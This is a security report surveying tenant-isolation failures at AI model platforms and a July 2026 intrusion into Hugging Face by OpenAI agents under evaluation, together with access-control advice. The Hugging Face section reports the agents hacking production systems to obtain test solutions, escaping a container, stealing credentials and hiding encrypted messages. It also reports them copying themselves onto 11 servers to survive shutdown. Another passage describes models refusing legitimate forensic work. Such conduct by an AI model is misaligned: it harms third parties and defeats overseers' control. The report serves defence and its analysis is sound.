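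Hugging Face, which intruders breached two years later, in July 2026, said it had resolved all the issues. It considered banning pickle files but kept them, with scans, warnings and stronger separation of the areas where models run. A ban would have blocked the researchers' route into the inference service but not their route into Spaces, which required no model.

Replicate is a platform for sharing and running models, which customers upload as container images. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a malicious image that ran the researchers' code as root inside its container. The container had no cluster credentials, and the researchers could not easily escape from it, but it shared its network connection with a trusted Replicate program. That program gave the model its instructions and exchanged unencrypted messages with a central request queue.

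The queue served many customers and required a password. The researchers did not have it, so they inserted their own commands into the trusted program's connection, which had already passed the password check. To avoid touching other people's data, they tested this on a request from a second account of their own. They received the user's prompt and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer before it reached the user. An attacker could have queried customers' private models this way without copying the weights.

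*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate's engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains how two weaknesses combined. The engineers knew that internal traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them time to add it. They had missed that the two programs shared a network. They removed the models' privileged network rights on February 2, 2024, within a day of speaking with Wiz and just over two weeks after its first report. Since February 20, they have encrypted all internal traffic from models. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

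### Later isolation failures

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a conference talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), described a flaw that affected many providers at once. The flaw was in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the NVIDIA GPUs that most AI platforms depend on. The toolkit checked where each file path led before mounting any files in the container, but each mount could change where the next path led. With a specially built image, the researchers could open the host machine's file system. MLflow's first webhook check had a gap similar to the toolkit's.

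They used the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, on two platforms. At Replicate, the machine's files contained the password to the central queue, so they could again read and alter other customers' requests. Encryption could not prevent this because they no longer needed to intercept traffic. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they found powerful Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave them access to models, source code and customers' secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit.

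Ben-Sasson and Riancho conclude that a container should not be the only barrier between customers, and recommend adding virtual machines or gVisor, which places another layer between a container and the host's operating system. Their results support this well, since in both cases a single flaw in widely used third-party software was enough to get out of the container.

In a more recent failure, which involved no attacker, the model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's Workers AI put text from other customers' requests into 155 answers between August 27 and September 9, 2026, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026). Cloudflare used one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to write the answers. The first group passed its intermediate results, called the KV cache, to the second. Following common practice, Cloudflare saved time by not clearing the memory for these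 results between requests, and new data overwrote the old.

Cloudflare had configured the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, although the cache had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but expected the model server, SGLang, to reject prompts that did not fit. It did not, and all 155 answers followed prompts above the limit. Security researcher Gadi Evron reported the problem. The leak revealed pieces of text, not weights, and an attacker apparently could not choose whose text appeared.

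Attackers also broke into AI platforms during this period. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine platforms, including Fireworks AI and Lightning AI, disclosed incidents in October 2026, and it had added three more by November 3. It links the series to attacks by AI agents and to LLMjacking. These incidents provide little evidence about tenant isolation, because a break-in at a platform does not by itself mean that one customer gained access to another's environment.

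### Whether AI platforms are unusually prone to these failures

Wiz argues that AI platforms are more prone to isolation failures because they let customers run models and training jobs, which in effect lets them run any code. The company also blames Kubernetes, which most of these platforms use. A provider needs to keep its own management systems apart from customers' programs, but in Kubernetes the two share machines, identities and networks, with only software separating them.

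In *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI* (Schuman, 2024), Forrester analyst Jeff Pollard said that most of the issues in the SAP study concerned configuration and infrastructure and could endanger data in any cloud service, not just AI services. He agreed that the findings were correct but thought better isolation and configuration would have prevented the problems. Hugging Face similarly wrote that the defences against many attacks on AI systems are "long standing and well known".

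Vaibhav Malik, an architect at Cloudflare, agreed in the same article that AI may not have directly caused SAP's flaws. But he said that running arbitrary code for training creates a complex isolation problem, and that traditional sandboxes are often inadequate in AI environments. Meghan Anzelc, a consultant, focused more on organisational problems. She said data scientists often know little about security, while security teams may never have worked with people who need such wide access to data.

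Pollard is right about the causes at SAP, because a log server without a login and an installation tool years past its end of life would be faults on any shared cluster. General hosting platforms also run customers' code and fail in similar ways. For example, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its Containers service, which is not specific to AI, could expose data that earlier customers' programs had left on a disk.

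Wiz's claim that AI platforms fail more often than ordinary cloud platforms is also unproven. The company looked at AI platforms and published the failures it found, but it did not examine a matching group of ordinary cloud platforms.

Still, AI platforms have some additional weak points. Providers need GPU software such as NVIDIA's toolkit, and a KV cache exists only where a language model is running. Many people who handle models also see them as data, so a provider may accept an uploaded model more readily than an uploaded program. On either view, the platform's operator needs ordinary controls that work against a customer who is already inside.

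### A survey of open container registries

Researchers had to run code inside SAP AI Core and Hugging Face Spaces before they could reach a container registry, but many companies leave their registries open to the internet. For the Trend Micro study *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser scanned all public IPv4 addresses and found 8,817 supposedly private registries that anyone could read without logging in. About 70% of them (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads.

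Trend Micro's researchers inferred write access from how each registry responded to different types of web request, without uploading anything to check. This may have produced some errors in either direction. An independent researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded at 3,719 (81%). Uploading files to strangers' systems without permission is hard to justify, but the result makes Trend Micro's estimate more credible.

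Oliveira and Fiser then analysed the contents of 3,579 registries. They found 480 images related to AI, which contained 1,453 different models. Almost half of the models were in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving models between machine-learning programs.

The study does not explain how the researchers chose the 3,579 registries, so scaling the number of models up to all 8,817 would be unreliable. It also does not report how many registries held models, and a few companies could account for many of the models. The researchers had found no AI images in 2023, but that earlier study covered only registries at cloud providers, so part of the increase may come from the wider search.

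Some of the models were clearly proprietary. Several companies that sell surveillance systems to cities had left registries open, exposing models for recognising faces, inspecting traffic and analysing crowds. The researchers extracted models from the images, so a stranger could have done the same. They say they found the problem before attackers used it, but do not explain how they know. Many registries keep no record of who downloads an image, so even their owners could not tell whether an attacker had taken one.

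### What write access to a registry allows

Oliveira and Fiser simulated replacing a stored model in their own test environment. An intruder downloads an image from an open registry, changes the model inside, and uploads the altered image in place of the original. When the company next deploys that image, its servers fetch the altered version and run it as if it were the original, so the intruder doesn't need access to the servers.

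This attack depends on three failures: the registry is reachable from outside, it accepts uploads without a login, and the deployment system accepts the image by name without verifying its origin. Requiring a login would stop an attacker who has no credentials. Checking the image against a signature or recorded fingerprint would detect the change even if the attacker had stolen a valid password.

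An ONNX file contains the model's weights, a description of its layers, and the form of its inputs and outputs. The format has no built-in check of who made the file or whether someone has changed it. An intruder can therefore adjust weights, add or remove layers, or change how the model interprets its input. In a traffic system, for example, this might make the model classify a green light as red.

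Standard accuracy tests may miss an altered model that behaves normally except on inputs the intruder chooses. Making such a precise change takes skill, however, and a clumsy one would probably cause errors that users report. Oliveira and Fiser describe the procedure but do not measure how well an altered model passes tests, so their simulation is better evidence that an intruder could replace a model than that the change would go unnoticed.

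An intruder who can replace a model's container image can change the program inside it that serves the model, without altering the model itself. The altered program then runs with the server's credentials and can read users' requests or look for other stored models. Storing the weights in a safe format such as Safetensors does not prevent this, because the intruder's code is in the software around the weights.

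A writable registry also gives an intruder more time to replace a model than Hadad's attack on Vertex AI, which left only seconds. An image may stay in a registry for months, and every server that fetches it after the replacement receives the altered copy. Servers already running keep the old version until someone redeploys them, and a new build from the company may overwrite the intruder's image. Oliveira and Fiser warn that attackers could automate the process, from finding open registries to uploading altered images, and so repeat the replacement after each new build.

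## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a public model registry

Oliveira and Fiser replaced a stored model only in their own test environment, but in July 2026 an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest public model registry, and obtained write permissions. OpenAI was testing the agent for hacking ability, and the agent was looking for the solutions to its test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a colleague carried out at OpenAI, several agents worked together.

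The agents got in through the service that processes uploaded data sets, not an inference endpoint. The case still matters for model servers because the two kinds of service do similar work and need similar controls.

### A service that opens strangers' files

Hugging Face stores models, data sets and the applications its users host in Spaces. It also publishes software packages, including a widely used Python library for loading data sets. When someone uploads a data set, worker machines open and prepare the files so that visitors can view and search them on the website.

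Like a model server, such a worker interprets files from strangers while holding credentials for other systems. Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment. That environment therefore needs the same controls as a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests new code.

In July 2025, a year before the intrusion, version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's library removed the option to run Python code that came with a data set, as Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Before the details were public, Willison guessed that the agents had made the worker use an older version or had abused pickle. The company later named two other weaknesses that let uploaded files control the worker, both in a loader that reads each data set according to its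 configuration file.

### From an uploaded data set to the internal clusters

The first weakness let the agents use an uploaded file to read files on the worker. HDF5, a format for large scientific data, allows one file to refer to data stored in another. The worker restricted requests to outside addresses but not references to its own disk, according to 凤凰网科技's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The agents obtained the worker's source code and the secrets and tokens in its settings. The request forgery in MLflow had a similar effect.

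The second weakness was in how the worker handled templates, which are texts with placeholders that software fills in. The worker ran template text in a data set's configuration as code, so the agents could run their own programs in the worker's container.

The agents' container was privileged, meaning it had rights over the machine it ran on, and the agents could also get information from the cloud's metadata service. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* describes how they escaped the container and gained root access to the host. A well-confined container would have prevented the escape. Wiz's researchers had also reached the metadata service from a container at Hugging Face.

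The agents collected many stored secrets, including a key to the company's virtual private network and administrator credentials that several clusters shared. They used these to reach internal systems and source code. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), they went from running code in one container to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.

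According to 凤凰网科技, one set of credentials mistakenly gave access to several internal systems. The agents also obtained a private key for signing login tokens, so in theory they could have issued themselves valid credentials. Cancelling stolen tokens does not stop someone with the key from signing new ones, so the company also has to replace the key.

Rapid7 advises operators to give such workers only the permissions they need, keep cluster-level tokens and broad cloud credentials away from them, and separate them from the surrounding network. These limits would probably have confined the agents to the workers, though they would not have fixed the loader.

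Some of Hugging Face's controls held. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an allow list blocked a connection to a managed database, and that an execution policy stopped a malicious script in the company's software build system. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that controls also refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents nevertheless read one stored secret that contained 136 keys. Because the keys were stored together, a single permitted read exposed all of them.

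### What the agents did and read

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13.

The total of 17,600 actions covers the whole campaign, including the agents' earlier activity on other companies' systems. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, which was also the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The 4,914 actions of the two previous days therefore do not count as activity inside the company. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The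 agents made progress because they could quickly replace each failed attempt with another.

The agents sent their command output out through Hugging Face's own API and through data sets they had created as drop points. They also used public sites for sharing text and logging web requests. A firewall that blocked unfamiliar addresses would have stopped only part of this traffic, because Hugging Face has to let people upload and download data sets.

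The only customer content they accessed was five data sets whose names and files suggest a connection to the test. They also read operational records of searches on the data set service. Hugging Face found no other customer models, data sets, Spaces or packages affected.

Accounts differ on whether the agents got the answers they wanted. OpenAI said in a July 21 statement, quoted by Willison, that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Intelliway considers the attempt a failure because the agents accessed only five data sets. Hugging Face at first described the files more firmly as answers, but later described only an apparent connection. The safest reading is that the agents found material that looked relevant. Their access to five data sets does not prove that they got a complete set of solutions.

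The agents' caution also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. A saboteur would have had no reason to do this, so the lack of damage is weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped someone from deleting or altering stored models.

### How the impact statement changed

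Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on July 16, three days after the last recorded action. OpenAI identified its models as the intruder five days later. The July 27 timeline gave a much fuller account, which the company corrected in the following days.

| Subject | Notice of July 16 | Timeline of July 27, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Still under assessment | Five data sets accessed and some search records read |
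| Internal systems | Some internal data sets, several service credentials and several clusters | One internal database, credentials, secrets, production clusters and a few source-code repositories; write permissions obtained |
| Public models, data sets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | None affected apart from access to the five data sets |
| Released software | Container images and packages verified clean | No unauthorised code change, image or package released |
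| Duration | Movement through internal clusters over a weekend | About four and a half days in total, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face |
| Intruder | An autonomous AI system using an unknown model | Agents from an OpenAI evaluation |

The first notice understated the size of the intrusion but did not rule out harm to customers. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which was sensible because they could protect themselves without waiting for the company to finish its investigation.

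The conclusion that nobody had tampered with public models or packages still held after the longer investigation. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* stresses the limits of such findings. Hugging Face found no bulk copying from its database and no changes made to it from the machines it examined, but this does not establish that nothing left the company. The agents released no altered software, but they did obtain write permissions. Both facts matter when assessing the risk, because a malicious change to one of the company's packages could have run on the computers of everyone who installed it.

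Some summaries were more reassuring than the evidence supports. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says Hugging Face claimed that no user data was taken. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline, unless "taken" excludes data that an intruder opened and read.

Reuters had reported that the agents accessed systems at Modal, a cloud provider. Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. A Modal customer had left a program open to the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the attack.

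### Detection during a weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine noise in its security records. According to the company's first notice, this system detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. SANS explains that this was necessary because each of the agents' early probes looked too minor on its own to trigger an alert to staff.

Hugging Face found the intrusion without outside help. OpenAI contacted the company only after the public notice of July 16, and did not yet know that its own models were responsible.

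Hugging Face still detected the intrusion too late to keep the agents out of its internal clusters. They had administrator rights within 13 hours of running code on a worker, but the company did not cut their access until Monday, July 13. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the delay was at least partly in getting a person to act on the warning.

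Staff interrupted the attack once they acted. Intelliway reports that shutting down the vulnerable component stopped the escalation, and Kaspersky reports that the security team blocked the agents' access. Hugging Face's timeline does not support the account in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the agents got everything they wanted and went away, although they had achieved a great deal before staff intervened.

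### The response

Hugging Face lists its main measures in this order:

1. It closed the two weaknesses that had let uploaded data sets run code.
2. It removed the agents' access from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines.
3. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution.
4. It tightened its clusters' admission controls, the rules that decide which containers may start.
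5. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police.

According to SANS, responders rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean images. Replacing a machine was safer than trying to prove it was clean, because the agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the systems, and responders could not tell it apart from real rootkits. The agents had also installed copies of themselves on 11 servers so that some could keep running if Hugging Face shut down the others.

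The wider replacement of credentials was also justified. A first automated search of the evidence found only about a quarter of the leaked data. If the company had replaced only the credentials found in that search, many stolen ones might have remained valid. OpenAI's investigation later provided a partial check. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own systems, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

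Stricter admission rules address an attacker's move from the worker to its host and can, for example, block privileged containers from starting. Hugging Face did not publish its exact rules in the first notice, but this control would have made the escape considerably harder even if the loader had not been fixed.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identifies the measures that worked: replacing credentials on a large scale, rebuilding from fixed images and using AI to reconstruct events. Lee co-wrote it, so his favourable account for SANS does not independently support this conclusion.

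### Forensic work with a language model

The investigators had more than 17,000 events to analyse. They used their own AI agents to reconstruct the sequence, find traces of the intruder, list the credentials it had touched, and separate real effects from misleading activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The team first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models through their commercial service. The models refused a large part of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack much like carrying one out. Investigators need to submit the intruder's actual commands and malicious code, which such safeguards are designed to detect.

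Anthropic had chosen to accept some refusals of this kind. In a June 30 statement quoted by The Stack, the company said it had deliberately set its filters, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, to block some requests that were probably harmless. One reason for this caution is that attackers have tricked models into helping them by presenting their work as defence, as Soni and Singh note in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

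Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download such a model, so the team could run it on its own machines without the provider's filters. This also kept the attack records and the credentials in them within the company.

The model helped decode most of the agents' hidden messages, which the agents had split into pieces and encrypted. The key was in the agents' own logs. Decoding the messages showed that the leak was about four times as large as the first search had indicated, which gave the company a longer list of credentials to replace.

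The evidence shows that GLM-5.2, running under Hugging Face's own control, was valuable for forensic work, but other measures detected the agents and shut them out. Some supporters of open models claimed much more for it. Astral Codex Ten rightly objects to descriptions of a heroic defence, because the model analysed the records afterwards and did not identify OpenAI as the source.

### Whether trusted access would have solved the problem

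Hugging Face could arguably have avoided some of the refusals by applying before the breach for access to models with fewer restrictions, a reasonable step for a company that hosts other people's models and data sets. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes that gave vetted security teams this access. TechRadar reports that Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the breach.

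These programmes might not have been enough. PromptArmor notes that Anthropic's programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that approved security teams still reported blocked requests. Access to Fable 5 also required customers to let Anthropic record their requests and have people review them. Many companies could not accept this for attack records containing passwords or customer data.

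Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, objected to relying on a provider's approval at all. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an attack a team cannot have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. He said open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". Lee, writing for SANS, similarly argues that a process for requesting exceptions cannot replace a model the team has already tested.

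Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company's business depends on open models. In its notice, Hugging Face was more restrained and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, also told Soni and Singh that providers should keep their safeguards but control access more precisely, instead of applying the same refusals to everyone.

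The criticism is partly right. Opus was among the models that refused, and Anthropic's programme covered Opus, so earlier approval might well have allowed more of the work. But using Opus would still have meant sending stolen credentials to another company. For work that involves such credentials, a security team is better prepared if it has a tested model on its own company's machines. It can arrange trusted access as well.

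## What the cases share and which access controls apply

The six cases differ in how the outsider got in, how far the access went and whether anyone abused it.

| Case | What let the outsider in | Identity obtained | Could read | Could write | Known abuse | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, 2026 | Flaws in SGLang and the proxy in front of it, with no administrator's key set | Unpublished | Requests on one server, account details, agents' chat histories | Unpublished | Yes, theft of user data | SGLang patch, new credentials |
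| Ray clusters, 2023–2025 | A jobs interface without a login, open to the internet | The cluster's own account, often root | Models, data sets, cloud keys | Anything on the cluster, and some Hugging Face accounts | Yes, mining and theft of credentials | Login available from 2.52, on by default for all clusters from 2.61 |
| MLflow, 2026 | A webhook flaw, usable by strangers if the server had no login | The server's cloud identity | Stored models and whatever else the identity covers | Usually the same files | Yes, attempts to get credentials | Address checks in 3.15.0 and 3.16.0 |
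| Vertex AI, 2024–2026 | Permission to run a job or agent, a malicious model, or a guessable bucket name | Service identities that Google manages | Other deployments' models, the project's storage | The project's storage, in some cases | None known | Toolkit updates, and a narrower identity if the customer sets one up |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | An ordinary customer account and gaps in job isolation | Cluster administrator | Customers' code, data and cloud keys | SAP's container registry and builds | None known | Repairs on SAP's servers |
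| Hugging Face, 2026 | An uploaded data set that ran code | A worker's secrets, then cluster administrator | Five data sets, search records, internal secrets | Write permissions, apparently unused on models | Yes, by OpenAI's test agents | Loader fix, rebuilt machines, new credentials |

The common pattern is a small opening combined with a service identity that has broad access. MLflow's webhook flaw only made the server fetch a web page and show the reply, but the reply could contain credentials for every model the server was allowed to read. On Vertex AI, permission to start one training job gave access to all of a project's storage. NEAR AI's case is less certain because the company has not published which credentials or routes the attacker used to get from the inference server to its other systems.

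The cases differ in who could have prevented them. Ray was open by default, so its operators had to restrict access themselves. NEAR AI, MLflow's users and Hugging Face were running flawed software. An operator cannot patch a flaw before learning of it, but can limit in advance what the software is allowed to reach. On Vertex AI and SAP AI Core, the weakness was in the platform's design. Vertex AI customers can replace some of the default identities, but SAP's customers could do nothing to protect themselves.

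No published account of these cases documents an attacker copying a company's private weights. Researchers copied private models on Vertex AI, but in their own test environment. Attackers on one Ray server could reach an archive containing models, but there is no evidence that they took it. Many of the victims probably lacked the records that would show such a theft.

Attackers can also copy a model without accessing its stored files. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports a September warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA about distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Distillation requires only the prediction interface, so access controls on a registry do not prevent it.

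### Logins and separate management networks

Requiring a login stops people who can reach an interface from using it without credentials. It would have kept strangers out of the Ray clusters and open MLflow servers, and an administrator's key should have stopped the SGLang call that NEAR AI's proxy let through. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by agencies from five countries, recommends authentication and authorisation for every API that an AI system exposes.

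The login has to cover every function on the server, including those the operator never uses. vLLM's key does not cover all of them. Internal services need logins too, because an intruder may already be on the internal network, as Wiz's researchers were at SAP.

A management interface is safer still on a private network that users' requests cannot reach. The call used against NEAR AI could not then have reached the interface from the internet, even with a flaw in the proxy. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends separate management networks with their own authentication and auditing.

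This is hard to arrange when a model server handles predictions and management at the same address. The usual substitute is a gateway that forwards only a short list of prediction calls. A list of permitted calls is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new release may add a management call that the forbidden list doesn't include. Both arrangements still need a login, because server-side request forgery can bypass them.

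### One identity for each task

Giving server identities narrower permissions would have limited the damage in at least five of the six cases, more than any other single control. It stops an attacker who has compromised a server from reaching the rest of the registry, though it doesn't prevent the initial compromise.

The US standards agency NIST is preparing control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. In an outline released in January, NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents "unique, non-shared identities", and restricting each to specific data sets, model files and computing resources. A model server would then have its own identity, with permission to read only one model.

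The server also doesn't need to list the registry's contents, because the deployment system can specify exactly which file to load. Unit 42's researchers relied on permission to list software when they copied images on Vertex AI, so removing that permission would have made the copying harder even where read permission was too broad.

Training, registering and deploying should be separate rights as well:

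- The training job reads its data set and writes finished weights to a holding area.
- A registration service checks the weights and copies them into the registry. Nothing else can write there.
- The deployment system chooses an approved version and starts a server, but cannot change the files.
- The server reads its own model.

With this division, an intruder on a training cluster can submit a bad model but cannot release it, and an intruder on a model server cannot replace anything. This protection depends on the registration service checking each submission, because if it accepts everything, the bad model will eventually be released. NCSC-NZ recommends testing and approving each version before it enters the registry. NSA goes further for the weights themselves, recommending that access require two people.

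### Credentials that expire, and fewer places to send them

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copy, unlike the permanent cloud keys that SAP AI Core stored for its customers.

Short-lived tokens are less of an obstacle to stealing weights. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy 450 GB before a one-hour token expires, about three times the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. Tying the token to the machine, as Google now does for agents that have their own identity, is a stronger protection.

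Restricting the metadata service makes the credentials harder to get. Amazon's IMDSv2 and its hop limit help, but neither stops a program that runs directly on the machine. An operator can address this by fetching the weights with a small separate program and then starting the model server under an account that cannot reach the metadata service. The server then has no cloud credentials for an intruder to take, but it can no longer fetch a new version of the model by itself.

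Limiting which outside addresses servers can reach can stop a later step of the attack, when the intruder downloads tools or sends data out. The NSA recommends firewalls with allow lists, although data can still leave through permitted channels, as it did at Hugging Face. A rule that permits all traffic to a provider's storage service also permits traffic to an attacker's bucket there, such as the one in Hadad's test, so the rule has to name the company's own buckets or accounts.

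### Files without code and signatures on them

A data-based format such as Safetensors keeps a model file from running code when a server loads it. Using one would have prevented the code execution that followed Hadad's swapped model and Wiz's upload to Hugging Face. NCSC-NZ says such formats "rarely have significant downsides" and advises using them wherever possible.

A data-only format is right for most weights, though operators still have to review any program files that come with a model. The format also has to be safe at every stage. Unit 42 found that Vertex AI stored the code of deployed agents in a pickle file, and warned that anyone able to alter this file might run code in the agent's environment. Unit 42 did not test this. A data-only file can still contain altered weights that make a model misbehave.

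Signatures let users detect whether a model has been altered. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) launched a specification for signing models in June 2025, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. The accompanying software can sign models of any format and size.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the recommended procedure for signing models. The training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no permanent signing key for an intruder to steal. The job signs the model, and a log records the signature and the certificate. The company can monitor this log for models signed in its name without permission. Companies can also use their own keys, which may suit those that don't want a shared log to reveal when they release private models.

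When a server loads a signed model, it has to check that the files match the signature and that the expected identity signed them, because a valid signature from an unknown signer doesn't show that the model can be trusted. Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's model-signing project, recommends checking whenever someone uploads a model, selects it for deployment, or uses it as an input to another model.

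The model needs another check immediately before loading, on the same copy that the server will load, because someone could replace the model after an earlier check. The container image also needs a signature.

Signatures don't prevent theft, because a thief can read a signed file as easily as an unsigned one. NCSC-NZ also points out that verification cannot reveal changes made before the publisher signed. If an intruder controls the training job, the resulting model will still carry a valid signature.

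### A store of 40 models, before and after

Suppose a company keeps 40 private models in one storage bucket and runs each on its own server. All 40 servers use the same service identity, which can list and read the whole bucket. An intruder who gets the credentials of any one server can copy all 40 models. The company can redesign this in five steps:

1. It creates 40 identities and gives each one permission to read the approved version of a single model, without permission to list the bucket.
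2. It moves each server to its new identity and checks that the server still starts.
3. It removes the old identity's permissions. Until then, any copy of the old credentials that still works opens the whole store.
4. It takes away the servers' ability to obtain each other's credentials, which usually means putting them on separate machines or virtual machines.
5. It tests the result by trying to read all 40 models from one server. One attempt should succeed and 39 should fail.

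A compromised server now exposes one model. If the company skips the fourth step and ten servers share a machine, an intruder who gains root access to that machine can collect ten identities and read ten models. The deployment system can still assign any of the 40 identities, so it needs stronger protection than the servers and should accept no connections from them.

On Vertex AI, which allows at most 20 such identities per region, the company would have to divide the 40 models between at least two regions or projects.

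The redesign works less well if the 40 models are adapters for one base model. A single server can apply all of them, which saves a great deal of memory, but it must then be able to read them all. The company could split them among four servers with ten adapters each, so that a break-in to one server exposes only ten. Each server would need its own copy of the base model, so a 140 GB model would take up 560 GB of memory in total. A company whose customers compete with each other might find the extra memory worth paying for.

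The server's own model remains exposed in every version of this design. The server has to hold the weights in a form it can compute with, so an intruder who controls it can usually copy them from its disk or memory, and can read users' requests as they arrive. Confidential computing does not prevent this if the intruder is running code inside the protected area. The operator can still slow the transfer of the copied weights off the server.

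### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. Dividing that size by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time a thief would need to send the model out. Many models work tolerably well with their weights compressed to half a byte each, which would reduce this one to 35 GB.

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
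|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| Compressed weights, 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Adapter, 200 MB | 2 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Over the slower connection, the owner has more than a day to notice and respond to a transfer of the full weights, but almost no time if only an adapter is being transferred.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes such a limit a central control for the most valuable models. They want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even when an intruder controls the software and nobody has noticed the attempt. They say the model has to be much larger than the outputs that must leave, and otherwise the organisation needs other controls.

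Adapters are too small to meet this condition. To make the theft of 140 GB take 30 days, an operator would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 430 kilobits per second, which is tight but could still carry the text of many simultaneous answers. For a 200 MB adapter, the limit would be about 617 bits per second, or 77 characters per second, which is less than a single user receives from a reasonably fast model. Owners of adapters therefore have to rely on controlling who can read them.

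A bandwidth limit also only slows a transfer, so it helps only if someone responds before the transfer finishes. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, over a weekend. At 10 megabits per second, they could have sent out about 270 GB in that time.

The limit on outgoing traffic has to cover the storage service as well as the model server. An intruder who steals cloud credentials can download the weights from storage to another machine, and a cap on the server's connection does not slow that download. An outgoing limit on the server does not delay normal loading, because the weights travel into the server.

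### How the published guidance compares

The available guidance agrees on the main controls but addresses different readers.

NSA's guidance is the broadest on this subject. Besides logins and allow lists, it recommends storing weights in an isolated, highly restricted zone, keeping fingerprints of each release in a tamper-proof place, and inspecting outside models in a separate area before use. It is meant mainly for organisations that run externally developed models on their own premises or in a private cloud. A company deploying models on a managed platform such as Vertex AI has to adapt the advice, particularly because Google chooses Vertex AI's default identities.

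In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since an executive order in September. The document could help a laboratory prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it does not replace the 2024 advice on protecting stored weights.

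NIST's overlays could become the most useful source for auditors, because they add AI-specific advice to controls that many organisations already follow. NIST planned to release the first drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026, but on October 20 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, and organisations can choose which of its suggestions to adopt.

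NIST can still correct a weakness in the outline's section on preventing data from leaving, which focuses on deployed models and suggests that the impact may be lower during development and training. The Ray clusters are a strong counterexample, because many were training systems that held data sets, models and cloud keys. The section also deals mostly with attackers who extract information by querying a model, although copying the model file is simpler for anyone with the right credentials.

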